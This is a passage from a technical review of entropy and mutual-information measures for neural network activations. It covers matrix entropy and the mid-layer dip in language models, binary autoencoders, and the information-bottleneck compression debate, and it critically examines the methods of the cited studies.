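Two equally likely activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), have 1 bit of Shannon entropy but zero matrix entropy, because they lie on one line. A thousand equally likely activations on that line have about 10 bits of Shannon entropy and still zero matrix entropy. Matrix entropy can also be larger than Shannon entropy. If 99% of inputs give (1, 0) and 1% give (0, 10), each direction has about half of the total squared length. The matrix entropy S is then about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, while the Shannon entropy H(T) is 0.08 bits.

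The data processing inequality doesn't apply to matrix entropy either. An invertible linear layer that stretches one direction a hundredfold can reduce S almost to zero, and the next layer can restore it by undoing the stretch.

*Layer by Layer* includes a theorem that the lower bound based on scoring candidate inputs, which comes from the InfoNCE training loss, cannot exceed an entropy H(Z). The proof concerns Shannon entropy, but Skean and colleagues interpret H(Z) as the matrix entropy of the data set. The bound can exceed matrix entropy. For the thousand activations on a line, a scorer that recognised positions along the line could raise the bound to nearly ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, while the matrix entropy would still be zero.

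### Centring, length and other choices

Researchers can centre the activations by subtracting their average, and can normalise them by dividing each one by its length. The following values, in nats, are for 100 activations that start out at right angles to one another with length 1:

| Change to the activations | Neither step | Centred | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.61 | 4.60 | 4.61 |
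| One activation made 100 times longer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.61 |
| A vector of length 10, in a new direction, added to all | 0.10 | 4.60 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the long activation has a squared length of 10,000 and the others have 99 in total. Its direction therefore accounts for 99% of the total, and S falls from ln 100 to 0.10, although the other 99 activations haven't changed. Without the long activation, S would be ln 99, or 4.60. Normalising removes the effect of one long vector and centring removes the effect of a shared offset, so neither step can replace the other. A paper that reports matrix entropy therefore needs to state which steps it used and in what order.

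The dot product is one possible measure of similarity, or kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, the result depends on the scale σ, as in the kernel estimates of mutual information, but the dot product has no such scale. Multiplying all activations by the same number therefore leaves S unchanged. Skean and colleagues chose the dot product because other research suggests that language models represent many concepts as directions.

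A further choice is the order α in the general formula

S_α = ln(Σ λᵢ^α) / (1 − α),

which approaches the usual S as α approaches 1. Larger orders give small eigenvalues less influence (the appendix of *Layer by Layer* claims the reverse). In the example with one long activation, S_α is 1.37 nats for α = 0.5, 0.10 for α = 1 and 0.02 for α = 2. Order 2 is cheaper to compute because Σ λᵢ² is just the sum of the squared entries of the normalised matrix.

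Finally, the activations can come from one prompt or many. Prompt entropy uses the tokens of a single prompt. For data-set entropy, Skean and colleagues average the token activations of each prompt and compare these averages across prompts. If each prompt repeated a single token, and that token differed from prompt to prompt, prompt entropy could be near zero and data-set entropy high. Skean and colleagues offer a proof that, under idealised conditions, high prompt entropy leads to higher data-set entropy, but the proof omits the division by the trace. With that step included, data-set entropy is about ln N whether prompt entropy is high or low, as long as N is small compared with the number of units.

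### The first token and the mid-layer dip

In many language models, prompt entropy falls sharply in the early or middle layers and recovers towards the end. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) attribute this dip to the activation of the first token, usually a special marker that begins every text. In the same layers, this activation becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. Many attention heads also direct much of their attention to the first token, although it has little meaning, a pattern called an attention sink.

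The mathematics is the same as in the example with one long vector. Let M be the squared length of the first activation and R the total squared length of the others, and let a be the fraction of R that lies along the first activation's direction. That direction accounts for M + aR, so the largest eigenvalue is at least

p = (M + aR) / (M + R).

The other eigenvalues share at most 1 − p. Entropy is highest when they share it evenly, and with r nonzero eigenvalues this gives

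S ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1).

In the example, p is 0.990 and the bound equals the true value, 0.10 nats. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in Pythia 410M, a small model, the bound was loose in the early layers but almost exact in the middle ones.

In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, run on 7,500 school mathematics problems, the dip in matrix entropy, the long first activation and the attention sinks appeared together. Between successive layers, changes in the first activation's length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in matrix entropy, and 0.58 with changes in the number of sinks one layer later. The formula for matrix entropy all but guarantees the first correlation once one vector is much longer than the others.

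Their interventions are more informative about the cause. Each transformer block contains an attention step and a small feedforward network, or MLP. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed what the first block's MLP adds to the first token, and left everything else in place:

| Measurement in LLaMA3 8B | Ordinary model | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest matrix entropy | 0.02 bits | 0.4–0.5 bits |
| Share of heads with a sink at the first token | 0.85–1.0 | 0 |
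| Length of the first activation compared with the others | at least 100 times | within a factor of 2 |

(Their plots are labelled as normalised entropy, which has no unit, so the contrast is more reliable than the absolute values.)

Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the long activation in several stages. Removing one stage weakened the dip, and removing all of them eliminated it. The link with attention sinks is less consistent, because in some models the sinks remained after the dip had gone. In Gemma 7B, the same imbalance arises because the first activation is long from the start and the others become shorter.

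The first token's long activation is almost the same for every prompt, and it can lower matrix entropy without any change in the other tokens' activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the middle layers as a phase in which the model compresses information, but their results support a narrower conclusion for this reason. A researcher can test whether the other tokens' activations also become more similar by leaving out the first token or normalising the lengths before computing S. Soft binning already ignores length, so a single long activation counts no more than any other.

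The same explanation fits an earlier observation by Skean and colleagues, who measured matrix entropy at several points inside each block. Entropy dipped only mildly in the outputs of the attention step and the MLP, but it dropped markedly once the model had added those outputs to the running total that passes from block to block. They suggested that this addition filters out noise. A long first activation would produce the same pattern, because once written into the running total, it would stay there through the following blocks.

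### Intermediate layers and performance

The dip is of interest partly because the middle layers have often been found to be the most useful. In *Does Representation Matter?*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024) used each layer's activations as inputs for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. The average score was 49.8% with the last layer and 53.3% with the best layer in Pythia 410M, 64.7% and 66.8% in an 8-billion-parameter model adapted for such tasks, and 46.9% and 50.9% in Mamba 130M, which processes text with a running state instead of attention. The 2025 paper reports gains of 2 to 16 percentage points, often from layers near the middle.

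The 2025 paper also reports that layers of Pythia 410M with lower prompt entropy tended to have higher scores, and it calls the relationship strong. But the comparison covers only about two dozen layers from one model, and both quantities change smoothly with depth, so almost any measure that dips or peaks in the middle layers would correlate with scores that peak there.

Other architectures provide a better test. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout and Mamba's was fairly flat, yet middle layers outperformed the last layer in both, so a layer can be unusually useful without a dip in matrix entropy. Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to training a model to predict the next item in a sequence. As evidence, they found that an image model trained this way had a dip and was most accurate at mid-depth, while accuracy rose steadily through the layers of four image models trained differently.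 But Mamba is also trained to predict the next token, and its dip is weak, perhaps because it has no attention and therefore no attention sink.

The 2024 paper compares subjects instead of layers, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. In Llama3-8B, subjects with lower entropy in the intermediate layers tended to have higher accuracy. The correlation was −0.43, so entropy accounts for about 18% of the variation in accuracy between subjects. With 57 subjects, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.62 to −0.19, so the relationship is probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

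Prompt length could explain some of it. If the example with one long vector had 400 activations instead of 100, S would rise from 0.10 to 0.39 nats. Dividing by the maximum, ln N, doesn't correct for this, since the ratio still rises from 2% to 7%. Subjects with longer questions would therefore have higher entropy, and those subjects may also be harder.

Skean and colleagues found no such correlation in Mamba2-8B, and suggest that Llama3 does better because it compresses more effectively. But Mamba2-8B answered only 26.8% of the questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Most differences between its scores are probably due to chance, so they would be unlikely to correlate with entropy.

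Lower entropy also doesn't always accompany better performance. Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, has higher prompt entropy than the ordinary Qwen 2.5. The 2025 paper interprets this as a sign that the model retains more context. Matrix entropy alone can't show which layer or model is better if low entropy is interpreted as useful compression in one comparison and high entropy as useful detail in another.

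Some of the variation also remains unexplained. In the middle layers of the transformers, prompts from a set of medical questions formed two separate groups, one with high entropy and one with low. Skean and colleagues ruled out prompt length, difficulty and overlap with the training data as causes.

### Choosing layers for a draft model

*Surfing the Activation Wave* (Goel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses matrix entropy to choose layers for speculative decoding, preferring those where it is high. Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the large model checks together in less time than it would take to generate them one by one. The more proposals the large model accepts, the more time this saves. In a system called EAGLE3, the draft model receives activations from three layers of the large model, chosen by a fixed rule: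 one near the start, one in the middle and one near the end.

Goel and colleagues instead search for the set of layers whose combined activations have the highest matrix entropy. They concatenate the chosen layers' activations into one vector. The search adds one layer at a time and keeps only the best candidate sets at each stage. To reduce variation between prompts, they use only the 30% of tokens after which the large model's next-token prediction is most uncertain.

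For Qwen3-4B, the results were:

| Layers given to the draft model | Matrix entropy | Accepted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (the last layer) | 0.044 | lower than with EAGLE3's rule |
| 28 | 0.469 | matches or slightly exceeds EAGLE3's rule |
| 2, 18 and 33 (EAGLE3's rule) | 0.441 | the baseline |
| 5, 23 and 35 (highest entropy found) | 0.627 | 1.6–2.2% higher |

As a control, they trained a draft model on the three layers with the lowest combined entropy (0, 1 and 35), and it had the fewest accepted tokens of all. This supports the method, but the control also lacks a middle layer, and layers 0 and 1 contain little context. Testing a low-entropy set that includes a middle layer would show whether the poor result came from low entropy or from the choice of early and late layers.

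The best pair, layers 23 and 35, had an entropy of 0.625, and adding layer 5 barely changed it. Layer 35 has very low entropy on its own, yet it belongs to both the highest-entropy and the lowest-entropy set. Combining layers adds their matrices of dot products, so the result depends on how much their directions overlap and how long their activations are. A layer with much longer activations can dominate the total.

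Entropy alone was also not enough to choose a single layer. The first layer of Llama-3.1-8B has high entropy, so Goel and colleagues required the chosen layer to come from the second half of the network.

### Turning activations into bits

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an autoencoder that replaces each activation with a string of bits. For a layer with 2,048 units, it computes 8,192 weighted sums of the activation and records a 1 for each sum that is zero or more and a 0 for each negative sum. It then uses a second set of weights to approximate the activation from these bits.

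Training minimises the reconstruction error plus two small penalties, one on the entropy of the bits and one on correlations between pairs of bits. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so gradient descent can't adjust the first set of weights directly. Cho and colleagues use the slope of a sigmoid instead.

To estimate the entropy of a set of activations, they calculate the fraction xᵢ of activations for which bit i is 1, and then compute

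Ĥ = −Σ xᵢ log₂ xᵢ.

The printed formula sums over separate bits, but it isn't quite the sum of their entropies because it omits the term −(1 − xᵢ) log₂(1 − xᵢ) for each bit. As a result, a fair bit contributes 0.5 instead of 1. The omission matters less for a bit that is 1 in only 1% of cases, where the formula gives 0.066 and the true entropy is 0.081.

Even with the missing term, the sum would be only an upper limit on the joint entropy of the code, which is the entropy of the complete strings. The two are equal if all the bits are independent. The penalty on correlations pushes pairs of bits toward independence, but bits can be independent in every pair and still be dependent as a group. For example, 10 fair coin flips yield 1,023 bits if we record, for every possible group of flips, whether the number of heads is odd. Any two of these bits are independent and each has an entropy of 1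 bit, so the sum is 1,023 bits, but the joint entropy is only 10 bits because the 10 flips determine all the others.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations, each the sum of a random selection from r perpendicular vectors. Every vector had an even chance of inclusion, so the true entropy was r bits. The estimates closely matched r up to 512. The printed formula would give only r/2 for a code with one fair bit per vector, so either the learned codes contained extra bits or the software used a different formula. The test also favours the method, because the data really do consist of independent bits. With both penalties switched off, the estimates were clearly higher, so the strength of the penalties affects the result, much as a bin width does. The penalties in this test were five to ten times as strong as those used for the language model.

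### Longer prefixes in Llama 3.2-1B

Cho and colleagues took 262,144 texts and recorded the activations of Llama 3.2-1B at token positions 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 1,024. They trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of layer and position. In every layer, the estimated entropy rose with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off. In deeper layers, it was higher and levelled off later.

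With 262,144 (2¹⁸) texts, an estimate that counted complete codes could not exceed 18 bits, the ceiling at log N. The estimates reach almost 700 bits, which is possible only because the formula adds up the entropy of each bit separately. Its limit depends on the 8,192 bits of the code, and the sample is large enough to determine each bit's frequency to within about 0.1 percentage points. The ceiling at log N therefore does not cause the levelling-off.

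Cho and colleagues interpret it as a fixed bandwidth: a layer can hold only so much information about the text, and beyond that limit the model discards or distorts older information. The curves would look the same if the layer had room to spare but additional text added little that helped predict the next token. Feeding the model more varied text could distinguish the two explanations, since the estimate would stay at the same level if the limit were real.

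The autoencoder itself also loses information. Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same last-token activation in the models they tested, so small differences between activations can identify a long text. Training a code to reproduce the activations approximately does little to preserve these differences.

The comparison between layers is also weak because it depends on the scale of the activations. If a layer's activations were scaled up tenfold, the reconstruction error would also grow tenfold, while the penalty on entropy would stay the same. Training would then favour a more detailed code, and the estimated entropy could rise without any new information about the text. In a related experiment, the reconstruction error was about ten times larger at layer 14 than at layer 5, so the autoencoders don't describe different layers with equal precision.

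In a second experiment, Cho and colleagues gave the model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, preceded by up to eight solved examples. As more examples made the text longer, the model's accuracy rose and the estimated entropy of its activations at the last token fell. The researchers suggest that the examples help the model remove information irrelevant to the task.

The rise in entropy with depth in ordinary text need not contradict the mid-layer dip in matrix entropy, because the two measures compare different sets of tokens. Prompt entropy compares different tokens of one text, including the first, whose activation is very long. Each autoencoder compares tokens at the same position in different texts, so the first activation is never in the same set as the shorter ones that follow it.

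## What a fall in the estimate shows

In a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, the true mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is constant or infinite, so a fall in the estimate during training does not show that the network is discarding information about its input. Goldfeld and colleagues attribute the fall to activations for different inputs moving closer together until they can no longer be told apart after binning or adding noise. They tested this explanation first in noisy networks, which can lose information, and then in deterministic ones.

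### Clustering in noisy networks

As training increases the weight of the single tanh neuron with four inputs, the mutual information dips twice, around epochs 1,000 and 10,000. Each dip happens because the noisy outputs for another input of the first class merge with those for the rest of that class.

Here the outputs merge because tanh flattens near its limits, but an activation function without limits can merge outputs too. Goldfeld and colleagues also trained two leaky ReLU neurons in sequence, with the inputs 1 to 4 in one class and 5 to 8 in the other. Their leaky ReLU divides negative numbers by 10. Training moved the second class into the first neuron's negative range, where the outputs for that class drew closer together, and the mutual information fell.

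They then trained the network on 4,096 inputs, adding noise with a scale of 0.005 to every hidden layer. The fifth hidden layer has only three units, so its activations are easy to plot. The activations spread out along a curve until about epoch 28, and the estimated information rose. They began to form clusters around epoch 80, mostly of inputs with the same label, and the estimate fell. Later training pushed the clusters towards opposite corners of the cube of possible values, and the estimate fell further.

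Two variants of this network separate clustering from other features of training:

| Network | Noise scale | Test accuracy | Activations late in training | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 0.005 | 97% | Tight clusters | Rises, then falls |
| Tanh, near-orthonormal weights | 0.005 | 98% | Most units unsaturated, no tight clusters | No fall after small early fluctuations |
| Linear | 0.01 | 89% | Several clusters | Falls |

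For the second network, Goldfeld and colleagues followed every gradient step with a correction to each weight matrix W:

W ← W − α(WWᵀ − I)W,

where I is the identity matrix and α a small constant. The correction is zero when the rows of W have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so it pulls the weights towards that state and keeps them from growing large enough to saturate most units. Both the clusters and the compression disappeared. The linear network shows that clustering doesn't need a nonlinear activation function either. Projecting activations onto fewer dimensions can bring inputs together if they differ mainly in the directions that the projection removes.

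As a check that doesn't involve entropy, Goldfeld and colleagues compared distances between activations that share a label with distances between activations that don't. In the ordinary tanh network, activations with the same label formed visibly tight groups from the third hidden layer on, but they did not when the weights were near-orthonormal.

Clusters can also form without a fall in information. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the noise much larger, the activations still clustered but the information hardly fell, as with the single neuron. In a ReLU network, many activations gathered near zero while others moved outwards without limit. The two effects roughly cancelled, so the information stayed almost constant.

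### Binned entropy in deterministic networks

To connect these results with the published plots, Goldfeld and colleagues also binned the activations of the noisy networks, with bins ten times as wide as the noise scale. H(Bin(T)) differed from the mutual information, but the two rose and fell together. In a deterministic network, H(Bin(T)) can still fall while I(X;T) stays constant. Binned entropy in a deterministic network therefore measures clustering at the chosen bin width.

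Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, illustrates the role of the width with 512 inputs in four equally common classes. Suppose each class forms its own cluster. The same activations then give roughly these values:

| Bin width | H(Bin(T)) in bits | Information about the class in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the gaps between inputs | 9 | 2 |
| Larger than a cluster, smaller than the gaps between clusters | 2 | 2 |
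| Larger than the whole set of activations | 0 | 0 |

If the inputs start out scattered and then form these clusters, bins of the middle width give a rising estimate of information about the class and a falling estimate of information about the input. So clustering by class can produce both phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported.

Geiger adds that shrinking all the activations also lowers the estimate when the bins are fixed. Bins that adjust to the size of a layer's activations, like those of Chelombiev and colleagues, rule out this cause. Comparing distances within and between classes also helps, because shrinking reduces both in the same proportion.

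Activations can cluster even when the estimate stays flat. In the convolutional network for MNIST, the entropy with two bins per unit stayed near ln 10,000 in every layer, because the layers have so many units that almost every image had its own cell. But when Goldfeld and colleagues binned single units in the third layer, the entropy of most units fell during training. For bin widths from 0.0001 to 0.1, the average fall was at least 0.002 nats per epoch, or about 0.26 nats over the 128 epochs. The distances between activations also showed clustering. In the two fully connected layers, distances within classes had separated from distances between classes after one epoch, while in the two convolutional layers they overlapped about as much as they did for the raw images.

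Clustering is worth measuring in its own right. If images of the same digit produce similar activations and different digits produce distant ones, a later layer can separate the digits with a simple boundary, and small disturbances rarely change the answer. Binned entropy takes little computation and can track clustering in narrow layers. However, H(Bin(T)) falls whenever activations draw together, whether or not they belong to the same class. Checking whether the clusters match the classes also requires measuring the information the activations carry about the label, or the distances between activations.

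### Low information without tight clusters

Goldfeld and colleagues followed each network through training at a fixed noise scale. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) studied about 500 trained networks in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* and found that comparing different networks is harder. All the networks had noise in their computation, so their mutual information was finite. Adilova and colleagues measured clustering by dividing the variance within classes by the squared distance between class averages, so a small value means tight, well-separated clusters.

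Half of the experimental set-ups used networks that learn how much noise to add. Training rewards these networks for accuracy and penalises information about the input beyond what the label provides, and adding more noise can reduce the penalty. The other set-ups multiplied activations by random factors with an average of 1, a continuous form of dropout.

In both groups, networks with tighter clusters tended to have more information about the input. The rank correlation between information and the clustering measure was −0.75 on the training data and −0.83 on the test data in the first group, and −0.46 on the training data in the second. The correlation also depended on the training settings, and was −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three configurations that Adilova and colleagues examined separately.

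For networks that learn their own noise level, this is compatible with the earlier experiments. If the distance between two activations halves while the noise falls to a tenth of its previous level, the activations are closer together but easier to tell apart. A stronger reward for accuracy both tightened the clusters and reduced the noise.

This explanation doesn't cover the dropout networks, where the relative size of the noise was fixed. Adilova and colleagues suspect that how well a network generalises influences both quantities, but leave testing this to future work. They also caution that their estimates depend on the estimator. For dropout, they used the kind that McAllester and Stratos proposed. Their results rule out inferring tight clusters from low information, or the reverse, when networks differ in their noise or training.

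### Does compression bring generalisation?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed more broadly that compression explains why trained networks perform well on new inputs. Intuitively, a layer that doesn't retain the irrelevant details of its training examples can't rely on them. The claim also has some theoretical support. Geiger notes that for inputs with finitely many values, an estimate of I(X;T) appears in a proven upper bound on the gap between training and test performance. But an upper bound limits only how large the gap can be, so a network that retains more information about its inputs may still generalise better.

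The noisy tanh networks provide a counterexample. In the ordinary network, the test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200 and kept rising until training ended, while the fourth and fifth layers were compressing. The network with near-orthonormal weights showed neither compression nor a rise in test loss. Goldfeld and colleagues infer that compression and generalisation may not be causally related. The comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the constraint on the weights could improve generalisation in some other way, but the result shows that compression is not enough to prevent overfitting. Geiger points to similar evidence from Saxe and colleagues, in which a strongly overfitted tanh network compressed, while two linear networks, one that generalised well and one that overfitted, did not.

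Nash and colleagues trained two ReLU networks on MNIST, an ordinary one and one meant to overfit, which used only 100 examples and no dropout. Their lower bound on the information about the input was considerably higher in the overfitted network, which they take as support for the compression account. The networks differed in both the amount of training data and the use of dropout, so the comparison can't show whether the extra information caused the overfitting.

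Another of their experiments suggests that the kind of information matters more than the amount. They trained three networks on digits that had been shifted, rotated and distorted on a larger canvas. The information values below omit H(X), so only the differences are meaningful:

| Network | Bound on information about the input, minus H(X), in nats | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | −699.55 | 98.7% |
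| Convolutional with global pooling | −704.01 | 98.9% |
| Fully connected | −715.17 | 95.0% |

Global pooling keeps only each filter's largest response, wherever in the image it occurs. When Nash and colleagues generated images from the activations of a network with global pooling, the images kept the digit's style and orientation but lost its position, which is irrelevant to the label. This network was the most accurate. The fully connected network had the lowest bound and the lowest accuracy, yet images generated from its activations still had the digit in the right place. The bounds may also differ because some networks' activations are harder to invert.

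Of the 20 studies in Geiger's review, six argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation and fewer argued for one. He finds the evidence against it more convincing. He mentions an exception in the final softmax layer, where two groups found that compression accompanied generalisation. That is plausible because a confident network assigns nearly all the probability to one class, so its outputs fall into few bins. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), which proposes a broader version of the theory, also accepts that ReLU networks generalised well without a compression phase.

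### Binary networks

Binary networks, whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1, allow a cleaner test of this link. When two inputs produce the same pattern in a layer, no later layer can produce different outputs for them. Nothnagel and Geiger ran 125 experiments three times each, training each of the 375 networks for 3,000 epochs. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (images of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of objects) and the task with 4,096 patterns. Only the fully connected hidden layers were binary. Many experiments also used weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every training step, at one of ten strengths.

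Compression is measured here as the highest value of the estimated information during training minus the average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the highest value. A layer that peaks at 8 bits and averages 4 over the last 50 epochs has a compression of 50%. In the large majority of experiments with weight decay, compression was at least 25%. In one MNIST network with an accuracy of 96.8%, the final estimate was only slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which suggests that the layer had reduced the images to about ten patterns, one for each digit.

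The measure is positive whenever the peak comes before the end of training, so frequent compression in this sense does not confirm the two phases. In the runs that Nothnagel and Geiger plot in detail, the peak came in the first epoch. They suggest that random starting weights produce random binary patterns, which have high entropy, whereas the small initial activations of an ordinary tanh network occupy few bins.

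They then calculated the rank correlation between the information in a layer and the network's accuracy at the end of training. If compression helped, the correlation would be negative. Some of the results for the last hidden layer were:

| Data | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, five hidden layers | −0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5, a small convolutional network | −0.64 |
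| 4,096 patterns | Fully connected, four hidden layers | 0.55 |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected, three hidden layers | 0.77 |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected, with a bottleneck of 2 to 10 neurons | 0.86 |

Of 19 correlations in total, 12 were significantly positive and four significantly negative. (Two of the positive ones come from layers too wide for the 800 or so available samples.)

Bottleneck width explains the highest correlation. Two binary neurons have only four possible states, so a network with a two-neuron bottleneck can't distinguish ten kinds of clothing. Across widths from 2 to 10, narrower bottlenecks should reduce both information and accuracy. This shows that a network is less accurate when it loses information it needs, which is consistent with the compression account.

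Whether a study finds a positive or negative correlation between information and accuracy can depend on which strengths of weight decay it compares. A network with too little weight decay may overfit, and one with too much underfits, meaning that it fails to learn even the training data. Suppose five networks with increasingly strong weight decay have 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 bits of information and accuracies of 70%, 75%, 80%, 75% and 70%. The correlation is −1 across the first three networks, +1 across the last three, and zero across all five.

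Nothnagel and Geiger regard a small LeNet5 network on CIFAR-10 as the typical case. Its accuracy rose and then fell as weight decay increased, and the overall correlation between information and accuracy was weak. They write in the text that information fell with weight decay in this network, but in the plot's caption that it rose. Either trend could produce both positive and negative correlations. In the three-layer network on FashionMNIST, information and accuracy rose together and later fell together, so the correlation was positive. In the MNIST network with a correlation of −0.76, stronger weight decay increased the information but lowered the accuracy. They found this surprising and did not explain it.

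A layer can have low entropy because it has dropped irrelevant details or because it has learned little, and H(T) doesn't distinguish the two.

### Networks that discard nothing

*i-RevNet* (2018) presented a convolutional network designed so that the input can be recovered exactly from the last convolutional layer. On new images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was as accurate as conventional networks with a similar number of layers. This suggests that a network can generalise well without discarding information before that layer, although the step that turns the layer into class scores can still discard some.

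*Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) reached a similar result with a different design. Each block of a residual network adds a correction to its input. If the correction always changes by less than the input does, the block's input can be recovered from its output. Under most settings of this constraint, the error rate on MNIST was 0.40% to 0.42%, compared with 0.38% for the same architecture without it. Invertibility itself therefore raised the error only slightly, but the strictest setting, which severely limited how strongly the blocks could change their input, raised it to 0.86%.

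These results show that a network can generalise well without losing information in its hidden layers, but they don't rule out a role for clustering. *i-RevNet* attributes its network's performance to the classes progressively separating and contracting with depth. With suitable bins, H(Bin(T)) could fall from layer to layer in such a network even though every image could still be reconstructed exactly from the hidden activations.

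### Recovering a layer's own input

Another approach is to try to reconstruct a layer's input from its output. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) did this for nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer applies its filters to one small patch of its input at a time. For each layer, they took one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder to predict the patch from the layer's output at that position. For every layer after the first, the patch comes from the output of earlier layers rather than from the photograph.

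Recoverability is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reproduces on 8,000 other images. In seven of the nine networks, it fell from close to 1 in the first layer with filters wider than one position to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last of these layers to 0.79 in the last.

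The best predictor of recoverability was the number of directions the patches occupy per filter. Four layers of ResNet50 each have 128 filters and patches of 1,152 numbers, but their recoverabilities were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. In the layer with 0.85, about 3.5 directions per filter contained 98% of the variance, compared with about 7 or more in the other three.

Training had a smaller and less consistent effect. In 10 of 13 networks, including four trained on CIFAR images, the trained filters made patches less recoverable on average than random filters did. The average differences ranged from −0.103 to 0.039, and several were too small to be reliable. So the low values in deep layers are mostly not evidence that the network learned to discard its input.

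A low value also doesn't mean that the layer as a whole has lost the information. Neighbouring patches overlap, so the outputs at other positions contain part of what is missing from the output at one position. If a layer with 128 input channels applies 128 3×3 filters at every position, it turns each patch of 1,152 numbers into 128. But the complete input and output both have 128 numbers per position, so there need be no overall reduction.

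Unlike entropy, recoverability also depends on the decoder. In layers with many more input directions than filters, it kept rising as the decoder got wider. It also gives more weight than entropy does to directions with high variance. Suppose a patch has one direction with variance 100 and ten with variance 1, and the output has noise of variance 0.01. A layer that keeps only the first direction has a recoverability of 0.91 and carries 6.6 bits of information, while a layer that keeps only the other ten has a recoverability of 0.09 and carries 33 bits.

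Spiridonov and colleagues found such reversals with Gaussian patches modelled on four layers of ResNet18, where they could calculate the mutual information exactly. In three of the layers, the trained filters carried less information than random ones at every noise level. In two of those three, the trained filters still had higher recoverability than the random ones when the noise was low. A change in recoverability therefore doesn't reliably show even whether mutual information rose or fell.

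### Loss at a realistic resolution

The best reply for defenders of the compression account is that exact recoverability is the wrong standard. If a thousand images produce activations within 0.0001 of each other, and the later layers respond to all of them in practically the same way, the remaining differences play no role in the network's computation. On this view, a measurement at a realistic resolution is more relevant than the true mutual information, and a fall in binned entropy is a loss of information that the later layers could have used.

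The noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues lend this some support. Training with noise of scale 0.1 left the number of errors on MNIST almost unchanged, so a network can learn the task without relying on differences between individual activations that are much smaller than 0.1. But the reply works only if the researcher chooses the resolution based on how the network behaves. The next layer can magnify small differences, and it may be far more sensitive in one direction than in another. In the 8-bit tanh networks of Lorenzen and colleagues, for example, an analysis with 30 bins showed compression even in layers that kept almost all the patterns distinct.

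One way to check a bin width is to round each activation to the centre of its bin while the network runs, and pass the rounded values to the later layers. If accuracy and predicted probabilities barely change, the network doesn't need the differences that the bins remove. If they change noticeably, the binned entropy leaves out differences that the network uses. The check has to be repeated at several points in training, because the later layers' sensitivity to rounding changes as their weights change.

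A well-chosen resolution would justify calling a fall in the estimate a loss of information for practical purposes, but it would not restore the link with generalisation. Binary layers have no differences too fine to measure, yet in Nothnagel and Geiger's experiments with them, lower information still went with higher accuracy in some networks and lower accuracy in others.

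## What entropy says about the computation

Even an accurate estimate of a layer's entropy describes only the distribution of its activations. The network's computation also depends on the weights that later layers apply to those activations, which the entropy doesn't measure. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with different entropies. What the next layer can compute from a layer's activations can also differ greatly between layers with equal entropy.

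### Same function, different entropy

For any positive number a, ReLU(az) = a × ReLU(z). If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a, and divide its outgoing weights by a, the next layer receives exactly the same sums as before. Here is a single unit with no bias and an input X that is uniform between 0 and 1, before and after such a change with a = 8:

| Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Passed to the next layer | Differential entropy, bits | Binned entropy with width 1/8, bits |
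|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2X | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 2X | 3 | 6 |

Both entropies rise by log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If X is uniform between −1 and 1 instead, half of the activations are zero, so the differential entropy is minus infinity in both rows. The binned entropy rises from 2.2 to 3.9 bits.

Each unit in a layer can have its own scaling factor. If the layer's activations have a joint density, the factors a₁, …, a_d change the differential entropy by Σ log₂ aᵢ bits, so choosing them suitably can give the entropy any value without changing the network's predictions. Fitting the bins to the layer's overall range removes the effect of a factor shared by all units, but not the effect of unequal factors. Unequal factors also change matrix entropy.

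Training restricts the scale of the activations somewhat. A penalty on large weights favours incoming and outgoing weights of similar size, so two networks trained in the same way may end up with similar scales. But a difference in entropy between networks trained in different ways may reflect only the training method.

### Same entropy, different computation

Let x₁ and x₂ be two independent fair bits, and let x₁ XOR x₂ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal. Suppose one layer stores the plain code (x₁, x₂) and another stores the XOR code (x₁, x₁ XOR x₂). Each code has four equally likely states, so each has 2 bits of entropy, and either can be converted into the other without loss.

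Now suppose that a later unit reads the code linearly. It forms a score s = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + b and predicts that the answer is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The best such reader can extract these amounts of information, in bits:

| Quantity | Plain code | XOR code |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the code | 2 | 2 |
| Linear reader's information about x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Linear reader's information about x₂ | 1 | 0 |
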